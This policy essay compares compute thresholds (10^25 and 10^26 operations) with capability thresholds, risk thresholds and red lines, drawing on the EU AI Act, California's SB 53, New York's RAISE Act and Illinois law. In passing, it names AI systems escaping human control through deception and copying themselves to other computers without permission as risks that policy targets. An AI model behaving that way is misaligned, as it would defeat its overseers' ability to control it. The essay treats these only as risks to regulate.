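# Capability Thresholds and Red Lines as Alternatives to Compute Thresholds in AI Policy

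## What a regulatory threshold does, and the kinds there are

A capability threshold is a limit defined by what an AI model can do or help a person do. Laws and company safety policies use these thresholds to identify models that need special treatment, or to set the point at which a developer must act. A red line is a stricter limit, fixed in advance, that an AI system, its developer or its user must not cross. Policymakers discuss both mainly as alternatives to compute thresholds, which are limits on the amount of calculation used to make a model. Compute thresholds still dominate AI law. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations, and laws in California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26.

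Compute appeals to lawmakers because developers can calculate it in advance. But people worry about a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or about a system that its operators can no longer control. A compute threshold uses the number of operations as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for these dangers.

### Training, and why a law needs a line

A modern AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer combines with a user's input to produce an answer. To train a language model, the developer starts with more or less random parameters. The computer predicts the next word in a piece of text, compares its guess with the real word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then train the model further, for instance on problems where a correct solution earns a reward.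 Each arithmetic step in this process, such as multiplying two numbers, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare this total to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's operations per second to the car's speed. Compute thresholds apply to the total. More training compute has generally produced more capable models, though capabilities have occasionally jumped unexpectedly.

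A law about catastrophic risk should not cover spam filters, so it has to specify which models it does cover. These are usually called "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. The term alone does little to identify which models qualify. As *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out, nobody can enforce or obey a rule about a category of product without some way to tell which products belong to it. If the law leaves the term vague, some companies will overcomply out of caution, others will break the law without meaning to, and courts will have to decide the remaining cases.

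*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule: compare some quantity with a set value, and give more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Such thresholds are common in other fields. US law treats banks with at least $250 billion in assets as "systemically important", and it exempts businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping duties. These lines are always a bit arbitrary because risk rises gradually, and a bank with $249 billion in assets is not much safer than one with $250 billion. The California definition also assumes that there is a number to compare, but capability thresholds are often defined only in words.

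### Coverage and intervention

Thresholds have two uses. A scope threshold determines which models or developers a rule covers. An intervention trigger is a condition that, once met, requires or permits an action such as stronger safeguards, a pause or a shutdown.

Suppose a law covers any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers of covered models must test whether the model gives novices substantial help in making a biological weapon, and if it does, they must restrict access and secure the parameters against theft before release. The developer of a hypothetical model, Heron, plans to use 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so it knows months before training starts that the law will apply. It cannot know whether the safeguards will be required until it can test the model. The tests find no substantial help, and Heron goes on sale. Six months later the company trains Heron further on scientific problems,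 tests the new version, and finds substantial help. The law already covered Heron, but now it also requires the developer to restrict access and secure the parameters before releasing the new version.

Meanwhile a rival trains a model with the same ability using 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The model meets the trigger's description exactly, but the trigger has no effect because the law never required the rival to run the test. Even a well-designed trigger does not apply to models below the scope threshold.

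The two jobs also tolerate different amounts of error. If a threshold covers a harmless model, the developer has to do some testing and paperwork, which Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, calls a compliance tax. A false alarm from a trigger can stop a product. This is roughly why Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, accept compute as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but reject it as a test of whether a risky release may go ahead, for which they recommend capability. In their view, each kind of threshold has its own function, so one can't substitute for another.

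A law can also combine two measures for the same job, using "or" to cover more models or "and" to cover fewer. The May 2024 version of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed that year, covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP *or* models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The second clause was there to catch capable models that took little compute. The final version dropped it and covered models that were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP *and* cost more than $100 million to train, which kept the bill from covering cheap models as the price of compute fell.

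### From inputs to harm

The possible measures follow the steps by which AI is developed and used. A company has money and staff, it uses them to obtain compute and data, the resulting model has certain capabilities, people use the model, and some of that use does harm. Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds into four families along this sequence, each with precedents outside AI.

| Measured on | Example for AI | Precedent | When the answer is available |
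|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Head count, revenue | US employers with at most 10 workers are exempt from certain injury logs | At any time |
| The cost of the model | Training compute, money spent | Permits for plants emitting 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant | Before training, as an estimate |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | At most 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | After training |
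| The impact | Number of commercial users | Extra EU duties for online platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release |

The case for measuring the developer is that models keep changing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that many model-based thresholds failed to capture the first reasoning models, which were clearly at the frontier, and that future models may keep learning after release and so no longer be fixed objects. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, conclude that frontier statutes should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Bommasani and colleagues are wary of this because leading AI companies can be small by ordinary measures such as head count, while a huge firm in another industry that is only trying out AI would fall under the rule. Their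 objection applies most to generic business measures, and a threshold on AI spending would avoid much of it. California's current law combines measures, defining frontier models by compute and reserving its strictest duties for developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do rather than the inputs used to build it, so they still apply when developers learn to get the same ability from less compute. But most dangerous abilities are also useful. The skill that helps a chemist find a medicine can help someone else find a toxin, and how much harm results depends on who has access and how well society can defend itself. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) shows that companies deal with this differently for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold is based on what the model can do, such as automating a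 whole attack against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's is based on uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it, and requires enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale". The same model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm itself. Older industries have used risk thresholds for decades. US aviation guidance allows a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues report that, for British nuclear plants, the risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, regulators typically require operators to bring the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

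For AI, Anterola and colleagues set out what the sum would look like. For each route of attack, multiply the number of attempts a year (N) by the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and by the damage per success (h). Do this with and without AI, and subtract:

added harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

In a made-up example, 1,000 attempts a year with a 2% success rate and $10 million of damage per success would cause $200 million of expected damage a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, expected damage rises to $600 million, an increase of $400 million. Anterola and colleagues then multiply the increase by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a service open to the public, lower for a service limited to vetted customers, and possibly higher than 1 if the developer publishes the parameters, because anyone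 can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. The same model might therefore fall below a risk threshold as a restricted service and above it as a free download, whereas a pure capability threshold would classify it the same way in both cases.

Aviation regulators can estimate risk from crash records and well-understood ways for an aircraft to fail, but AI regulators have much less evidence to use. Anterola and colleagues describe their own cyber inputs as illustrative priors, which shows how far off a usable risk threshold is. To get some of the benefit now, Koessler and colleagues suggest deciding how much risk is acceptable, tracing how a capability could lead to harm, finding the level of capability at which risk would exceed the limit, and setting the capability threshold there. When they looked in 2024, companies seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could cause a catastrophe,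 and much less how likely it was to.

Red lines differ from all of these more in what happens when they are crossed than in what they measure. A developer that crosses a capability threshold usually has to add safeguards and can then continue its work. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". A red line makes no exception for mitigation. It can prohibit a behaviour, such as a system copying itself to other computers without permission, or a use, as the AI Act does when it bans systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people. The wording has to be right from the start, because a developer on the wrong side of a badly drawn line cannot comply by adding better safeguards.

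A threshold based on something closer to the harm targets risk more accurately, but it usually can't be applied until later. Bommasani and colleagues note that this delay rules out some duties, because a law can hardly govern how a developer handles its training data if the developer learns only after release that the law applies. Measurement also gets harder, since there are accepted ways to count FLOP but far less agreement on how to test for danger. Outside checking is not always harder, though, because an outsider can rerun a test on a finished model, whereas checking a compute figure may require monitoring the data centre. In practice, these reruns are often limited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators mostly get the access an ordinary customer has, at the developer's discretion, for a few weeks at best and often for days.

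In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum judges capability thresholds an effective compromise, closer to the harm than compute and easier to measure than risk. The Forum is an industry body whose members write such thresholds for themselves, so its approval is to be expected, but Koessler and colleagues reached much the same view from outside the companies. The Forum adds a further type, the outcome threshold, which depends on whether the model could uniquely enable a scenario leading to a specified intolerable result. Bommasani and colleagues advise matching the measure to the aim instead of favoring a single measure. They suggest exempting small firms by size to protect start-ups and using test results to prevent misuse.

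### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a law that tells people to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, and a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. A legislature writing a rule has to work out what is dangerous only once. Under a standard, every court has to work it out again, and everyone who wants to obey has to guess. People also get less warning, so some give up harmless activities out of caution and others go ahead with harmful ones by mistake.

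Qualitative criteria, conditions in words that take judgment to apply, are standards. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, defined its most important category partly by "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". The order left the Commerce Department to write precise technical conditions, and used 10^26 operations as a placeholder until it did. A trigger can be vaguer still, without even a standard behind it. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria".

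Rules and standards differ by degree, and a standard can become more like a rule. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, gives the example of a law against releasing "hazardous substances". If everyone knows that the courts will rely on a particular government study of which substances are hazardous, the law already works almost like a list. A precedent has a similar effect. For AI, the obvious equivalent of the study is a benchmark, a standardised set of tasks or questions with a score. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 went partway towards a rule by referring to "benchmarks commonly used" to measure general performance, but it didn't name any. To write a full rule, the drafters would have had to specify the test, the passing score, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts it gets.

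Such a test takes a lot of work to write and soon goes out of date, because developers can train for it and models can become too capable for it to be useful. The Institute for Law & AI (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned that discrete, quantitative thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete. This happened to US export controls in the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Commercially available machines soon passed the limit, the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly, and eventually the metric itself stopped making sense. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to be able to replace the measure as well as the number.

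Who holds the benchmark also matters. Anterola and colleagues found that companies often use internal, proprietary tests to apply thresholds stated in words. Such a test gives the company something close to a rule, while everyone else still has only a standard. The researchers propose a numerical minimum for all companies, measured in a shared way that outsiders can audit.

In Kaplow's analysis, rules suit situations that recur often, such as thousands of dry cleaners disposing of the same fluid, while standards suit rare and varied cases. Only a few companies build frontier models, and each model is new, which favours standards. But if a court decides what a standard requires only after a catastrophe, the decision comes too late. Kaplow notes that the difference between rules and standards may disappear for decisions about future conduct, such as licences, because people get a definite answer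 before they act. A capability threshold expressed in words is therefore much easier to defend when somebody has to apply it before a model is released.

### Four questions to ask of any threshold

Because these details matter so much, two policies that use the phrase "capability threshold" can have little else in common. Four questions help identify the differences.

1. What is the exact wording? This covers whether the criterion sets scope or triggers action, and how much judgment it takes to apply.
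2. Who decides, and on what evidence? Bommasani and colleagues point to earlier AI policy in New York, where companies judged for themselves whether they were in scope and there was "widespread null compliance".
3. When can anyone know the answer? It may be before training, after training or only after release, and a duty cannot start before then.
4. What follows once a model crosses the line? The consequence can be anything from a report to a regulator to a permanent ban.

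## The compute line: 10^25 and 10^26 operations in law

All four questions have short answers for a compute threshold. The criterion is a number of operations, which the developer counts and can estimate before training starts. In the US states that use this method, developers that cross the threshold have duties to publish and report. Any capability threshold has to compete with that simplicity. An executive order introduced the US threshold of 10^26 operations as a stopgap, and state laws still use it although the order has been revoked.

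### How a placeholder became the standard

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models". It defined these by their dangerous abilities and gave three examples, which were making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model also met the definition if someone could easily modify it to have such abilities, and safeguards against misuse did not exempt it. The model also needed at least tens of billions of parameters, so the definition wasn't based purely on capability.

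Companies had to report planned training as well as finished models. Because it is hard to know what a model can do before it exists, the reporting requirement used a placeholder threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A separate rule covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, which could perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days at full speed.

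Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so 10,000 of them would need about a year to reach 10^26. No model on the market had used that much when Biden signed the order. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Models over 1e25 FLOP* that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25, about a fifth of the order's threshold. Maldonado complains that these definitions have no strong technical basis, which is fair as to the exact figure, since no experiment shows that danger starts at 10^26.

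President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislatures kept using its compute threshold. California's legislature had already included it in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, objecting in his veto message that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". A year later, he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold but much lighter duties.

*California Senate Bill 53* (AGORA, 2025) covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model trained only on DNA would probably not qualify, so California has no equivalent of the executive order's lower limit for biology. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification.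 The law applies to a developer as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past that threshold.

The law then separates developers by revenue. Every frontier developer has to publish basic facts about each new frontier model it releases, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A "large frontier developer", defined as one that had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year together with its affiliates, must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to describe the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities. California thus uses compute to decide which developers the law covers, and lets companies set their own capability thresholds.

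*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the concessions to opponents that narrowed the bill. Lawmakers raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, excluded foundation models below the compute line, and removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers.

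New York's RAISE Act was originally quite different from California's law but is now nearly the same. The original version covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). JD Supra reports that it also covered some distilled models (smaller models that learn from a larger model's output) if they had cost over $5 million in compute. A "large developer" was one that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 dropped the cost floor and the clause on distilled models. The amendments also replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

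Illinois copied the template in SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed in July 2026. The main addition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), is that large developers must hire independent auditors every year from 2028 to check their compliance. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's lower line of 10^25 operations creates only a presumption, which a developer can try to rebut.

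### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler begin with scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and a model's prediction error. More compute lowers the error, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more damage, partly because people can misuse it and partly because more people will rely on it. Each of these relationships is loose, and Heim and Koessler admit that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk.

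The argument for compute thresholds is mostly practical. A developer can calculate training compute cheaply and estimate it before training, early enough to ask for better security. Cloud companies can confirm the figure without learning proprietary details of the model. Compute tracks cost, so a high threshold automatically exempts small companies. A developer that tries to avoid the rule by using less compute will generally get a weaker model, which is less of a worry.

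They propose using compute only as a first filter. Developers above the line would notify the regulator, and capability tests would determine the safeguards. A regulator could require some precautions based on compute alone, as long as the developer can drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

A compute threshold is useful as a filter because testing is expensive. Transformer's late-2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that measuring dangerous capabilities directly would mean evaluating every new model, including thousands that plainly couldn't cause a catastrophe. Large companies could afford this, but startups couldn't. This is a good argument against testing every model, but a weaker one against capability thresholds in general, since a law could exempt small developers and require tests from the rest.

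Counting operations is also much harder for outsiders than for developers. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 operations and could not rule out another 22. It rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and for many of the others it worked backwards from benchmark scores. When Epoch tried this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the EU's line, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. A regulator with legal powers could demand the records, and a cloud provider could confirm them, but a company that owns its data centre has no outside provider to do so.

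Compute thresholds can also miss improvements made after the main training run. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the main run, because the fine-tuning that follows usually adds about 1% to the total. But they also report that improvements made after the main run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. On those figures, a developer could train a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, improve it afterwards, and get the performance of a model trained with 10^26 or more. SB 53 counts the later training, but with only 1% added, the model's total would still be about 2 × 10^25.

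### The same ability for less compute

Training methods keep improving, so Heim and Koessler's claim that developers can't cut compute without losing capability holds only for a given method. In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, the policy writer Dean Ball contrasts compute with the size of a bank. Banks generally want to grow even though bigger banks face stricter rules, whereas AI companies would try to use less compute even without a law, because it costs money. A threshold gives them one more reason. He cites a model from the company Cohere that beat the original GPT-4 about a year later with roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters.

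Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, and that the compute needed for it falls by a constant factor r every year. After t years it takes

10^26 ÷ r^t operations.

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. By the third year it is below both the American line of 10^26 and the European line of 10^25, though it is as dangerous as before.

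Three is a cautious choice, close to the 2.83-fold yearly improvement from a 2024 study cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the least compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every two months. The best current estimate is probably Anson Ho's, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Counting all training compute, he guesses that the improvement is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold.

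| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Ho's range) | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3 years 4 months |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2 years 1 month |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 | 1 year |
| 50-fold (high end of Ho's range) | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 8 × 10^20 | 7 months |

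At Ho's best guess for the rate, 100 A100 chips running at full speed could train the ability from three years earlier in a little over five weeks. At the high-end rate, one chip could do it in a month, which is a good reason to doubt that the high-end rate could last three years.

Ho himself calls the evidence shoddy. Companies rarely publish their training compute, and benchmarks go out of date too quickly to show long trends. A constant yearly factor also may not make sense at all. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that save more compute in larger training runs. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer that language models use today. In the experiments, as Epoch AI describes them, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient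 at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, part of the measured progress came from companies building larger models, and small developers benefit less. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. They also leave out better training data, which Ho thinks accounts for much of the improvement.

Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually, so regulators have time to adjust the line. Transformer gives more weight to the argument that leading companies keep scaling up, so a new dangerous ability should appear first in the models with the most compute, which the threshold catches. Regulators can then raise the line if the tests find nothing. Transformer explicitly leaves aside what to do once smaller models catch up. On this view, a compute threshold gives early warning, and the last column of the table shows roughly how long the warning lasts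 under a fixed European line. An ability that first took 10^27 operations would give the same length of warning under the American line.

Even the early warning is not guaranteed. Transformer's example was a line set between GPT-4's compute and the amount people then expected GPT-5 to use. But according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training for a smaller model. Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-4.5 was 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If both the comparison and the estimate are right, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, was below 10^26. Epoch thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute again, so the drop may have been temporary.

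### Distillation and computation at the time of use

Efficiency improves across the whole field over several years, but distillation can give one developer most of a model's abilities almost at once. The developer has a large "teacher" model produce answers and trains a smaller "student" on them. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, the student of a model trained with 10^26 operations would take 3 × 10^24, which is below both lines. DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards and did much simpler tasks, so the ratio may not hold for abilities like designing a pathogen.

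Maldonado lists other ways to make a small model from a large one, including pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little. SB 53 seems to cover pruning better than distillation. When a developer modifies an existing model, the law counts the compute from the original training run, so a pruned copy should still be above the line. A distilled model can start with new parameters, and SB 53's definition doesn't mention the compute used to train the larger model it learns from. New York's original $5 million test was meant to cover distilled models, but the state dropped it to match California.

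A developer can also use the computation later, when somebody runs the model. If software can check an answer, for instance by running a piece of code, the system can make a thousand attempts and keep one that works. Reasoning models write long chains of working before they answer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability which needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a system that does much more work per answer. These figures are illustrative, not measured. None of the thresholds the paper examines counts the computation used to produce answers.

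Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, made the best-known version of this criticism in 2024. As Ansari summarises it, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that much depends on how people use a model after training. Heim and Koessler answer that she overlooks the limited purpose of compute thresholds. Her objection would defeat a rule that decides whether a model may be sold, but it matters to a first filter only if the filter misses dangerous models, which distillation and heavy computation at the time of use make more likely.

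As a fix, Transformer suggests counting the computation used for reinforcement learning, or even for generating answers. SB 53 already counts reinforcement learning. Counting answers would take away the main advantage of compute for regulators, because a developer can't know before training how much computation its customers will use. Heavy computation also makes each answer expensive, which limits casual misuse, but someone planning a biological attack may need only a few good answers.

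### More models above the line

Some capable models drop below the threshold, but the number above it keeps growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model that Epoch estimated to be above 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many will follow. It estimates the size of the largest future training run from investment and chip prices, assumes that other models will be distributed below it much as they were in the past, and counts how many would exceed the threshold.

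| Scenario | Notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment stalls | about 10 | 61 |
| Past trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
| Investment booms and spreads | about 80 | 528 |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Lawmakers meant the threshold for a handful of exceptional systems, but it would then cover a large part of the industry.

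These numbers overstate the burden somewhat. Epoch counts models, but one company can make many of them, and SB 53 requires a risk framework only from developers with over $500 million in revenue. On the other hand, Epoch leaves out obscure models and doesn't count later versions of the same base model separately, while California requires a new transparency report for every substantially modified model.

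Lawmakers could raise the line as the frontier moves, and some want to. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, starts at 10^26 and would let a new Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the official could not lower the compute line. But the efficiency example is a reason to lower it. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the limit has to fall once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it, and that regulating by compute would probably become infeasible if they could train such models on a single consumer graphics chip.

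Hyperdimensional presents this as a dilemma. If the line rises, the rules cover only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller companies reach the same abilities soon afterwards. If it stays where it is, the rules eventually cover much of the industry. Heim and Koessler accept that more efficient training is a reason to lower the line and that evidence that the covered models are harmless is a reason to raise it.

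A threshold set relative to the largest training run would at least limit how many models it covers. In Epoch's middle scenario, only about 11 notable models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. But a developer would have to know how much compute its biggest rival had used, and companies often keep that secret. The threshold would also still miss abilities that had come to require much less compute.

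### Regulating developers instead of models

In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed a different answer, entity-based regulation. The law would select companies by a feature of the business, such as how much they spend on AI research, and its duties would apply to each company's work as a whole. Those duties would be the same whether a model took 6 × 10^25 operations or 6 × 10^26, and whether or not the company had distilled it from another model.

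The state laws are only partly entity-based. OpenAI counts as a frontier developer in California if it has trained even one model above the line, but most of its duties concern its frontier models. The risk framework applies to those models, the transparency report is due when the company releases one, and AGORA's text of the law merely encourages developers to report incidents involving other models. If GPT-5 was below 10^26, OpenAI could have released it without a transparency report under SB 53, whatever its abilities. A fully entity-based law would close that gap, and it would also suit duties that have little to do with any one model, such as protecting whistleblowers or preventing the theft of parameters.

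Which companies the law covers depends on how it measures them. Revenue is easy to verify, but it lags behind research. A laboratory with $2 billion from investors and nothing to sell yet would not be a large developer in California, even if it had the most capable model in the world. New York's original test of $100 million in compute spending would have covered it. Neither test would cover a small team that distils a dangerous model cheaply, so entity-based regulation depends on the assumption that the worst risks come from big spenders. That assumption is reasonable for abilities nobody has seen before, but it becomes less reasonable each year after an ability first appears.

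### Changing the definition

California's legislature anticipated this, finding in SB 53 that foundation models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary. The law doesn't cover these models, but a 2026 California proposal would extend coverage to dangerous models below 10^26 operations.

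SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department accepted public comments for the first review until June 1, 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. It can only advise, and the legislature has to make any change. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the department may recommend criteria based on what models can do.

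The law makes that recommendation rather hard to reach. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the rules will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria are close to the advantages that Heim and Koessler claim for compute. A capability test makes it hard for developers to tell before training whether the rules will apply.

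Maldonado wants Congress to settle the matter nationally. Writing in August 2026 for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, she called for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a "dynamic definition" of frontier models. The definition would describe capabilities relevant to the catastrophic risks these laws address, and the agency would consult companies and update it regularly. This would address both her complaints, that compute thresholds burden harmless models and miss dangerous ones. She doesn't specify which tests would count, what score would make a model frontier, or how a company would know before training whether the definition would cover its model. The agency could keep compute as a provisional filter until it had answers, which is roughly what Biden's order told the Commerce Department to do in 2023.

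## The EU AI Act: "high-impact capabilities" with compute as a presumption

The EU already has a definition that changes as the technology advances, and Maldonado cites it with approval. The AI Act puts extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class because of its capabilities, and training compute is only evidence of them. The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations can argue that it is not capable enough to belong in the class, and the European Commission can add a model trained with less compute. California allows neither, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model there, whatever it can do.

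### The legal test

Under Article 3(64) of the Act, capabilities are high-impact if they "match or exceed" those of the leading general-purpose models. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

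All of this applies only to general-purpose models, which can competently do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) again use compute as a rough guide. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 operations doesn't count, because it does only one thing. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

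*Article 51*, in the European Commission's online copy of the AI Act as of July 2026, gives two ways for a model to enter the systemic-risk class. The model can have high-impact capabilities, as measured by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" that include benchmarks, or the Commission can designate it by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

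A rebuttable presumption lets an easily proved fact stand in for one that is hard to prove, until somebody disproves the second fact. For example, courts in many countries presume that a person who has been missing for seven years is dead, and anyone who disagrees has to bring evidence. The AI Act presumes capability, which is hard to prove, from compute, which is easy to prove. The developer of a model above the compute threshold has to prove that it isn't among the most advanced, rather than the Commission having to prove that it is. This is reasonable because the developer has most of the evidence.

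Lawyers disagree about whether capability is enough by itself. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that it is necessary but not sufficient, and that a model must also present a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. The Commission partly agrees in its guidelines. It accepts that a model could have high-impact capabilities and no systemic risk, but the developer has to show this and cannot rely on the most obvious argument, that its safeguards have dealt with the risk. The Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risk, and that the developer has to keep assessing it. The guidelines give no example of an argument that would succeed.

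Oddly, the definitions also imply that a model clearly behind the frontier can't have systemic risk on the capability route, however dangerous it is, because systemic risk is specific to high-impact capabilities and only the most advanced models have those. The guidelines use this logic to explain how a developer can rebut the presumption.

### Notifying the Commission and arguing back

The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies allocate compute before a large training run, so under the guidelines they should estimate the total before they start and notify the Commission then if it is above 10^25. The notice has to give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. Developers who expect to stay below the threshold still have to monitor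 their compute use in case they cross it later.

Article 52 allows a developer to rebut the presumption only "exceptionally", and the developer must send its arguments with the notification. Often the model won't exist yet, so the guidelines allow forecasts of benchmark results, for instance from smaller versions of the model. They also strongly advise developers to supply details such as the number of parameters, the training methods and the tools the model will use. The Commission then decides whether these arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, taking into account how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold.

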